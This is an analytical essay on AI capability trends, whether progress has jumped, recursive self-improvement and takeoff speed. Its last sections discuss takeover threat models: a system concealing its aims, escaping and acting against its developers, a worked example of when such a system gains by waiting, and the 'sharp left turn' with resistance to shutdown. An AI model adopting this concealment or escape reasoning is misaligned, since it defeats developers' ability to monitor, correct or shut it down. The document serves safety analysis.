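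Epoch fits one straight line to the record-setting models that do not reason at length and another to those that do. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The second begins in mid-September 2024, 4.7 points above the first. Of the 12.7 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, roughly 5.2 come from steady growth along the two lines, 4.7 from the gap between them, and 2.8 from chance, because Sonnet was slightly below its line and o1 slightly above.

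There was a jump worth about nine months of progress at the old rate, but the change in slope matters more. If ordinary models had kept improving at 6 points a year, by September 2026 they would have been about 20 points behind the trend for reasoning models, with three quarters of that gap due to the difference in slope. AI Impacts also found jumps followed by faster progress in other technologies. In 1987 a new compound advanced the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

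Epoch's lines compare models from different companies, with different budgets. Two pairs in its data come closer to a controlled experiment. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1 on Epoch's index, and its reasoning version, R1, released 25 days later, scores 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model on the same day. The version that answers directly scores 139.0, and the version that reasons first scores 144.8. The intervals don't overlap in either pair. Teaching a model to reason at length therefore seems to add about six points almost at once, equal to a year of the earlier progress. This is a jump when plotted against time or training compute, but it may not be one when plotted against computation per answer, because the reasoning versions use far more of it.

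An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a single acceleration of about 90% and dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Reasoning could still be the cause, because the early date is probably a result of the method. Epoch AI acknowledges that it looks for only one breakpoint. An unbroken line with one bend can't include a jump, so the bend has to go near the point where the straight trend lines from before and after the jump would meet. If the line for reasoning models is extended backwards, the two meet in early February 2024.

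Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI capabilities have accelerated by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models did best on three of the measures: the index, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics score. Several curves that bend upward smoothly also did well, so the data do not exclude a steady acceleration with no jump.

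The remaining measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not concentrated on work under such restrictions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest break. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A general improvement in reasoning should also have raised WeirdML scores faster, so the result is some evidence that the gain was narrower than it appears from the index.

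The essay *General capability* makes the more basic objection that the index, like IQ, gets its units from the assumptions of a statistical model. Nobody knows whether the step from 140 to 150 is as big as the step from 130 to 140, and if it is smaller, progress may not have sped up as much as the slope implies. This is a good reason to doubt the change of slope but a weaker reason to doubt the jump, because rescaling can change the size of the difference between two versions of one model but not eliminate it.

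### METR's horizons, release by release

A time horizon has more natural units than an index because it is measured in human working time. The estimates below come from METR's January 2026 table, except GPT-4o's, which METR measured on the same tasks while comparing two versions of its testing software.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
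| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

Horizons followed a pattern similar to the index. They barely moved in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then grew twelvefold in nine months, doubling about every 80 days, while reasoning models arrived. Over the next nine months they doubled about every 113 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, each model's confidence interval overlaps the next model's, so a jump of less than about twofold between neighbouring releases would be indistinguishable from noise.

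METR's choice of tasks affects the trend it measures. When it replaced its 170 tasks with 228 others, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

In March 2026, METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its statistics. METR estimates an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A leftover penalty on large values of *β* had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Aigazine reported a first estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 6 to almost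 98 hours. The corrected estimate is just under 12 hours.

That figure makes Opus 4.6 look like a jump, because it is more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, released 73 days earlier. At one doubling every 131 days, METR would have expected the horizon to grow by about half. But when METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, about a third longer than Opus 4.5's. A few AI research engineering tasks accounted for nearly all of the difference. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of them, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the successes were genuine, since Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this type of work. So performance did jump on individual tasks, but whether the overall horizon jumped depends on how many such tasks the test includes.

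A model's estimated 50% horizon can also fall when the model does better on short tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

These problems get worse as models approach the limit of the test's longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three, and the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated. When a model completes most of the long tasks, there is almost no evidence of the task length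 at which it would succeed only half the time. Since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has therefore warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A real jump in 2026 could easily have been above the range that this test, the best-known one for detecting jumps, can measure reliably.

### Was 2026 another step?

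METR spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, along with results from unreleased Anthropic models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes much of this acceleration to AI's help with the research itself.

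Before METR's report, outsiders could see only the released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that these could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, though he had doubted that reading. The evidence for a steeper slope comes from the unreleased models. The same uncertainty arose in late 2024, also because a step and a change of slope look alike just after a break in a trend. It takes several more models to tell them apart.

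The evidence for the steeper slope is weaker than the interval suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's caveats, that the index consists of easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot check the work. METR states in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

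### Two measures that moved much faster

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Nobody tells the player the rules, and people can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, scored 62.7% in September.

Of the existing tests, this is the closest to the proposed experiment with unfamiliar board games. The leap in scores favours Yudkowsky only if the models' general skill did not jump at the same time, and it did not. Opus 5 is 6.6 points higher on Epoch's index than Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored 0.5%, which is roughly the rise the trend predicts for the months between them. Astra was also close to the trend. Epoch gave it 167, and Epoch's line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted 165.3 for early September.

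General test scores rose steadily while models' ability to learn unfamiliar games jumped, which is evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Two things weaken that evidence. First, the ability arrived over at least two releases, and in July a model could do about a third of the test. Second, there is no record from before March 2026, so nobody knows how long models had been very bad at such games, or whether developers started training on similar games once the test was public.

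On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% in a second run, for which the foundation used OpenAI's own software for managing context. This software controls how much of its earlier play a model can still draw on, and it raised the score by 37 points without any change to the model. If OpenAI had written it two months later, a graph of the best scores would show a jump from 63% to 100%, and people might well have mistaken that for a breakthrough in reasoning. Keeping track of what one has learned is part of solving a long problem, but a developer can add that ability from outside the model, and very quickly.

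The other fast-moving measure is how well models do without any written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested this on 43 sets of questions. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person three minutes, which gives it a time horizon of three minutes. The horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, and the paper's median forecast was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra came out less than five months after GPT-5.5, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 15 and 40 minutes.

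At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 15 should take more than two years, and going from 3 to 40 should take nearly four. This increase is the strongest candidate for a discontinuity in the record. Its exact size is uncertain because Astra answers nearly all the questions correctly, and the plausible range runs from 8 minutes to an hour. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, independently estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

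Astra gained most on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of look-ups from one entry to the next. A network with a fixed number of layers is weakest at these tasks. Astra may do more sequential work internally for each token it writes. Reasoning that used to be written out would then happen inside the network, and the total amount of reasoning could have grown much less than the horizon suggests. That would explain why a jump of several years on the horizon left the index close to its trend. This is a guess, and the scores cannot confirm it.

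### Most of the way is not the same as all the way

Test scores usually give credit for each question separately, which can hide whether a model is able to complete a long task from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute runs a simulated 32-step task on a computer network and records both how many steps a model completes and whether it finishes. One model completed 16 steps on average, and a later one finished the whole task in 3 of 10 attempts.

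Models that average 16 steps can have very different chances of finishing. One that always gets stuck at the same hard step halfway through will never finish, while one that has a 95% chance of completing each step, and stops at its first failure, also averages about 16 steps but finishes roughly one attempt in five. A model can also start finishing without a large rise in its average. If the later model's seven unfinished attempts had each stopped after 16 steps, its average would have been 21, less than a third higher than before.

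Anyone who needs the whole exercise done would get little use from the earlier model's 16 steps and a lot from the later model's three completions. The number of steps would still have shown that models were getting closer to completion. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the completion rate, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The result is a fairly good example of practical capability appearing while partial progress rises modestly, but it cannot show whether the later model got slightly more reliable at everything or overcame one particular obstacle.

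### Did GPT-5 find the deep patterns?

In his 2021 discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky doubted that a GPT-5 trained on text and human ratings would find "the deep patterns" that he thought serious scientific work requires. He exempted systems with a changed architecture from this forecast, and he did not claim that ordinary training could never find those patterns. He also argued that a system able to improve on human alignment research would be dangerous because of the power of the work, and he included systems produced by gradient descent, the standard training method.

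Taken literally, Yudkowsky's forecast has held up quite well. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is probably the closest match to the system he described, and Epoch counts it as the last leading non-reasoning model. It scored 137.6 on the index, five points below o1, which was ten weeks older. More text and more human ratings improved the models, but slowly. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released is a reasoning model, so it was also trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Yudkowsky's condition does not cover that kind of training, so GPT-5's successes cannot refute his forecast.

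A reader in 2021 would have taken something broader from his doubt, namely that developers needed new ideas about intelligence before their systems could do deep work. That looks much worse now. Checkable rewards are a different source of practice rather than a different theory of thinking, and developers applied them to language models of the familiar type. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch, the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. (The two figures come from slightly different sets, since Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in many of its problems.)

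In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. For these, mathematicians mostly need to check whether the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. The others lack this verification, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. It would be wrong to count all 722 as evidence against Yudkowsky's view until mathematicians have worked through them, but the verified ones alone are far more than most people would have expected from shallow pattern-matching.

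He can defend his theory by pointing out that he had already conceded to Ngo that a shallow system might prove even the ABC conjecture. That concession protects the theory, but it also makes mathematics nearly useless for testing it. If proving hard new theorems does not show depth, the theory has to be tested in fields where no computer can check the answer.

### Research without an answer key

Claims from such fields are harder to assess. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something important, but nobody can tell from these accounts how much of the thinking was its own.

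Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, so a model could not have read the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering, but the people who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

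This is the best direct evidence against the idea that models had acquired general deep reasoning by the summer of 2026. Agents could do engineering unaided that would once have taken a skilled researcher a long time, but the judgement needed to produce research worth reading had not improved as much. METR has seen a milder version of this gap in software, where agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole of their work than when automatic tests do.

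Two cases cannot establish very much. Even if these judges would have accepted half of all comparable attempts by human researchers, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. The judges were also comparing the agents' work with their own, and the models were older than Astra. It would be useful to repeat the exercise with each new generation of models on twenty or thirty unpublished questions. The judges should not know whether a person or an AI did the work, and they should mark the separate parts of the research as well as the result. If the marks for choosing and interpreting experiments rose a little with every release, acceptance would probably follow at a roughly predictable time. If those marks stayed near the bottom for several generations while engineering improved, and then rose suddenly, that would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky's threshold than anything in the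 index or the horizons.

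## Would a jump in reasoning make takeoff fast?

Suppose a new AI model could suddenly choose and interpret experiments as well as a good human researcher. That would be a jump in reasoning, but takeoff would be fast only if the model also greatly sped up the work of building its successors. This feedback from AI to AI research can be strong or weak whether or not reasoning jumps, so there are four cases to compare.

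A hypothetical developer's software doubles in quality every six months. Software means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. If feedback is weak, people still set the pace and every doubling takes six months. If it is strong, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. A jump brings three doublings on the first day. The table shows how long the software takes to double ten times, which makes it about 1,000 times as good.

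| Case | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No jump, weak feedback | 5 years | 6 months |
| Jump, weak feedback | 3½ years | 6 months |
| No jump, strong feedback | 23 months | 2 weeks |
| Jump, strong feedback | 9 months | 2 weeks |

With weak feedback, the jump saves a developer a year and a half, and then progress returns to its old pace. A developer with strong feedback and no jump trails the first developer for twenty months, then overtakes it and finishes more than a year and a half earlier. So a threshold in reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff.

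### The feedback condition

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, which would speed up the research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further doubling in software performance takes more work.

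Eth and Davidson write *r* for the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers do that work, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. This factor is less than 1, meaning progress accelerates, only if *r* is above 1.

They illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month and doubles the software's efficiency with its first two papers. Suppose each doubling below the threshold takes three times as many papers as the last. The first doubling takes two months. The resulting two AIs then need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write eighteen. Now suppose each doubling above the threshold takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Two AIs write the next three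 papers in a month and a half, the doubling after that takes about five weeks, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, though nobody knows how far those limits lie beyond the first AI able to do all the research.

Progress can be fast for a while even below the threshold. Eth and Davidson guess that software might double every month or two once AI takes over the research, because developers could run so many copies of it. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

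Nobody has measured *r* for a developer whose researchers are all AIs. Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson's best guess is between 1 and 4, after allowing for new abilities and for improvements made after training. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year. At 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 71% as long. They consider an explosion "at least decently likely", which is slightly more confident than a range with 1 in the middle can support. Months-long training runs could also slow the process, although a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run.

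Forethought says its analysis doesn't depend on discontinuous jumps in capability. Ordinary improvements would make takeoff fast if they fed back into research strongly enough.

### A steep climb without a jump

Davidson had already built a larger model of this kind in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He assumed that capability rises smoothly with effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. He estimated that automating all the tasks would most likely take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, with a range from ten times to a billion times.

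In the model, impressive AI attracts investment, which buys more chips. AI also takes over a growing share of the research on software and chips. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years, and become far better than people at nearly all of them within another year.

The final stage is so short partly because training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Davidson roughly estimates that a developer with enough computing power to train the first AI that could do all cognitive work could then run about 100 million copies of it on software research. Those copies could finish the next doubling of software within a month, even if it took four million years of human research.

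Most of these inputs are informed guesses, and Davidson's dates now look too late, since he expected the surge in investment around 2034. The acceleration still occurs under most changes to the inputs, but not if many researchers can't usefully work at once, or if they spend most of their time waiting for chips and experiments. The model also mostly leaves out the possibility that a new kind of AI needs much less computing. If Byrnes is right to expect a new paradigm, Davidson's smooth curve may apply only to the present one.

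### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared this kind of condition with figures from AI companies. They divide the feedback loop into three links:

- how much more research effort improves algorithms;
- how much more capable AI adds to research effort;
- how much better algorithms raise AI capability.

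Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

They set the elasticity of algorithms to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on improving it both seem to have tripled every year. They put the elasticity of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Research effort therefore has to rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for every extra point on the index.

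The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a little over half the strength it needs. It would have needed a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. Engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true gain may be even smaller.

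But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points made engineers 30% more productive and the last eight tripled their productivity, the recent gain would be about 14% a point, almost at the threshold. The other elasticities matter as much. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the required gain would fall to about 7% a point, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research inputs may have grown faster too, which would raise the required gain again. Their conclusion that the loops are not yet strong enough is a reasonable best guess, but it could easily be wrong.

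The laboratories' own figures show that researchers are using AI much more, but don't show how much faster research is going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Lines of code and spending are poor measures of discovery, since a researcher can spend $600 on experiments that fail.

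Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of people. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is the closest of these figures to a measure of research judgement, and it suggests a moderate improvement with no sign of a jump.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors say they are least certain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed is compatible with their calculation, because feedback can speed up research without being strong enough to keep it accelerating.

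### How a jump could strengthen the feedback

Although jumps and feedback are separate, a jump in reasoning could make feedback strong. If AI did nine tenths of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. A jump in reasoning that let AI do the last tenth as well would remove that limit. Judgement might be such a last tenth, since the agents that did all the engineering on two unpublished papers produced research the judges rejected. If AI acquired that judgement gradually, the limit would rise gradually too, to twenty times when people did a twentieth of the work and to a hundred times when they did a hundredth.

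A jump could also speed up progress more than the table of four cases implies. The table assumes that the jump uses up the ideas behind three ordinary doublings. If those ideas were still available and feedback were strong, eight times as many AI researchers would reach the next doubling in about three weeks instead of eleven.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to be better at some parts of this research than others, which would produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model has two necessary stages, each costing 50 units, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that stage cuts the total cost from 100 to 55, but a second tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to apple-picking robots that have so far picked only the low-hanging apples. Better reasoning would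 prolong the acceleration if it let the robots reach higher branches, but not if it only helped them pick the low apples faster.

Even a breakthrough usually takes time to reach a developer's best system, because researchers try a new method on a small model first and give it more computing power only if it works. Suppose a method makes computing power 100 times as effective, and its first trial uses a ten-thousandth of the computing power of the best existing model. The trial model is then only as good as a model built the old way with a hundredth of the best model's computing power. If the developer uses ten times as much computing power every four months, the new method catches up with the best existing model after eight months and reaches its full hundredfold advantage after sixteen. The best available model would therefore stay the same for eight months, then improve rapidly but steadily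 for the next eight.

The delay shrinks if developers can apply the method to models they have already trained, or if AI systems run the trials. A method that works only above a threshold might also show no benefit in small trials. Developers would probably abandon it, but if they scaled it up anyway, they might see the whole gain at once.

### Would the economy show a takeoff?

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever achieved. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. AI Impacts quotes a companion test in which output doubles over eight years before it doubles over two. It also gives Nick Bostrom's older definitions, in which slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones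 minutes to days. A takeoff of five years could therefore be slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by his test at about 30%.

The test measures how fast AI's contribution grows, not whether it jumps. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, argues that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on output until it was close to transforming the economy. A reply to the post considers AI that can replace people perfectly and whose output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Four years before the start of that year, AI produced almost nothing, so with even slight growth in human output, the economy doubles over those four years.

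The result changes if AI output grows tenfold a year. Suppose people produce 100 units and AI's output rises from 12.5 to 125. Total output doubles that year, after growing by only about an eighth over the previous four years. Takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI's output grew at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which is the borderline in the reply's example. But revenue is an imperfect measure of what AI produces, so the figure is weak evidence of which result to expect.

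Yudkowsky replied that regulation and slow adoption could keep output growing at its usual rate until very late. He distinguished products that people merely buy from those that help to make more of everything. Medieval people might have paid a fortune for synthetic gemstones, but cheaper steel would have given them better tools, more food and then more steel. He expected AI companies to sell entertainment and companionship first, because better technology doesn't help a builder who can't get permission to build a house. Tallinn cited Apple under Steve Jobs, SpaceX under Elon Musk and China under Deng Xiaoping as evidence that some people get around such obstacles. Yudkowsky answered that many of those changes took longer than four years.

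*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also objects to using output growth as a proxy for takeoff speed. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes takeoff in capability from takeoff in economic impact, and accepts that regulation could block the economic impact until AI takes over.

A threshold in reasoning would strengthen Yudkowsky's reply. Suppose AI below the threshold can draft a builder's letters but can't manage a building site, so output barely changes for years. If AI then crosses the threshold and becomes superintelligent eight months later, a construction firm that needs two years to change its methods will not have raised its output by then.

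Useful intermediate systems would weaken the reply. If AI could manage a small extension one year and a block of flats three years later, builders, insurers and regulators would have time to adapt, and output would probably rise before far more powerful AI arrived. Companies already sell many such systems, which have so far spread without much visible effect on the economy, as Yudkowsky said they might. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

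His reply also works only if the obstacles slow ordinary industry much more than AI research. That may be true of software, which a laboratory can improve without anyone's permission, but data centres need land, electricity and local consent. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States were cancelled because of local opposition. If AI research depends on a growing supply of chips, obstacles like these would slow takeoff itself as well as its effect on output.

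## Could a developer lose control of a system suddenly?

A slow takeoff would give developers more time to notice that a system was becoming dangerous, but they would still have to notice and know how to respond. A developer has lost control when it can no longer correct, confine or shut down the system. For a jump in reasoning to cause this without warning, the system's aims must differ from the developer's, because otherwise the jump would only make it more useful. The jump must also happen between two tests and be larger than the safety margin, which is the gap between the capability that sets off an alarm in tests and the capability that would let the system overcome its developer's controls.

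### How much warning would tests give?

Suppose a system could overcome its developer's controls once its time horizon at 50% success reached 128 hours, and the developer sets an alarm at one eighth of that, or 16 hours. Nobody knows the real danger level. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a developer relying on METR's present tests could hardly set the alarm higher.

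The horizon has to double three times to get from 16 hours to 128, which takes twelve months at one doubling every four months. At one doubling every 89 days, the rate METR estimated in January 2026 for the period since 2024, it takes about nine months. A single eightfold jump from just below the alarm level would leave no time.

Testing and responding use up some of that time. In the table, the developer tests every three months, so in the worst case the system passes the alarm level the day after a test and the developer doesn't find out for almost three months. The developer then needs six months to build better safeguards and check that they work.

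| Growth after the alarm level | Months from alarm level to danger | Months left at the next test (worst case) | Months to spare after responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 9 | 6 | None |
| Doubling every four months, plus a twofold jump | 8 | 5 | 1 too few |
| Doubling every four months, plus a fourfold jump | 4 | 1 | 5 too few |
| One eightfold jump | 0 | 0 | 6 too few |

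A twofold jump is enough to turn a three-month margin into a one-month shortfall, and METR's measurements can barely distinguish a jump of that size from noise. Monthly tests would give the developer up to two more months in every row except the last. Safeguards that were already built and checked would give the developer six more months, and only they would help in the last row.

An eightfold jump leaves no warning only if it starts close to the alarm level. A jump from 2 hours to 16 sets off the alarm with twelve months left. If the jump starts at 64 hours, the alarm will have gone off eight months earlier. A developer could add alarms at lower levels, but these would go off while systems were still harmless, and people might learn to ignore them.

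The horizon may also be the wrong measure, because it is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, and an escape has to succeed only once. Under Ord's model of a constant failure rate, a system with a 16-hour horizon has a 1 in 256 chance of finishing a 128-hour task. If a thousand copies tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 98%. Real copies would not be independent, since repeated runs of one model tend to fail at the same tasks. Hundreds of failed attempts would also be hard to miss. Still, a developer running many copies has a smaller safety margin than the table suggests.

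### Why might control end abruptly if capability rises smoothly?

The calculation assumes that tests reveal what a system can do and what it is trying to do. A system that hid either could remove the warning without any jump. In 2021 Tallinn asked Yudkowsky what this would look like in a machine-learning experiment, and Yudkowsky described several phases:

- **Open plotting:** the system has worked out that it could get more of what it wants by taking control of its surroundings, but it hasn't realised that it should keep this to itself.
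- **Concealment:** it understands its operators well enough to expect them to stop it, so it behaves well and waits while its abilities grow.
- **Escape:** its operators can no longer confine it, whether or not it has tried to leave.
- **Action:** it moves openly against them, because further waiting would cost it more than it gained.

Tallinn imagined a slow-motion disaster in which an AI cares more about winning surely than quickly. Yudkowsky agreed about the strategy but said the disaster would not look slow to people. He argued that a system with better than a 90% chance of success might still wait to improve its odds, and people would notice nothing until it acted.

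An example with invented numbers shows how steady growth in capability can end in an abrupt act. A system in the concealment phase has a 10% chance of failing if it acts now, and that chance halves every month as its abilities grow. Each month there is also a 1% chance that the developer replaces it. Waiting for the first month lowers the risk of failure by 5 percentage points, which outweighs the 1% risk of replacement, so the system waits. After three months the risk of failure is down to 1.25%. Another month would lower it by only about 0.6 points, less than the risk of replacement, so the system acts. Its capability grew steadily throughout, and its developer saw three months of good behaviour before it acted.

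If the chance of replacement were 6% a month instead, the system would act at once and accept a 10% risk of failing. Developers replace their models every few months, so a hidden system might have to act early, and a failed attempt might warn people. Yudkowsky thought a young AI that expected its developers to erase it might try to escape too soon, though he suspected that counting on this was closer to science fiction than to realistic planning.

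He thought it more likely than not that systems would plot openly before they could conceal it, possibly with a large difference in ability between the two stages. Developers would then probably see warning signs, but he doubted that they would interpret them correctly. If they trained a system to stop plotting and the plotting seemed to stop, they might credit the training when the system had in fact started to hide its plotting.

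No experiment supports this order of events, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. He suspected himself of preferring tidy scenarios with predictable endings, when something more chaotic could easily happen first. He also suggested that the open phase might be short, because systems that learn to predict human writing get a lot of practice at modelling people who are modelling other people. However, he thought nobody was close to being able to read GPT-3's thoughts, whereas reasoning models now write out much of their working where developers can read it. Developers may be starting to see less of that working, given how much more GPT-6 Astra can do without writing anything down.

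### The sharp left turn

A system with the right aims would have no reason to hide them, so the worst kind of jump in capability would be one that also undid whatever had made the system behave well. Soares predicted such a change in 2022 and called it the "sharp left turn". Pope later argued against this idea with his cultural account of human evolution.

In Soares's example, a fictional company called OpenMind trains a system in many games and simulations. The system pursues goals its operators describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game and answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then its abilities start to carry over to fields far from its training, and it begins to resist shutdown.

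Soares expected a system's abilities to survive this change and its good behaviour to fail. He argued that nearly every task rewards accurate beliefs and effective plans, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same general skills. But those skills can serve any goal, and nothing pushes the system as strongly towards the goals its developer intended. He compared this with natural selection, which gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these led to offspring. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their purpose.

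The sharp left turn doesn't require an AI to improve its own design. Soares pointed out that humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

Shah had already disputed the contrast between skills and aims in the log of his discussion with Yudkowsky and Soares. He argued that a system trained on internet text would learn a lot about human values from it. Training on people's judgements might then connect the system's behaviour to concepts it already had. Soares answered in 2022 that knowing about a goal is different from having it, just as people can understand natural selection and still use contraception. That seems right, but it also means that a system's good answers to moral questions can't be evidence against his view.

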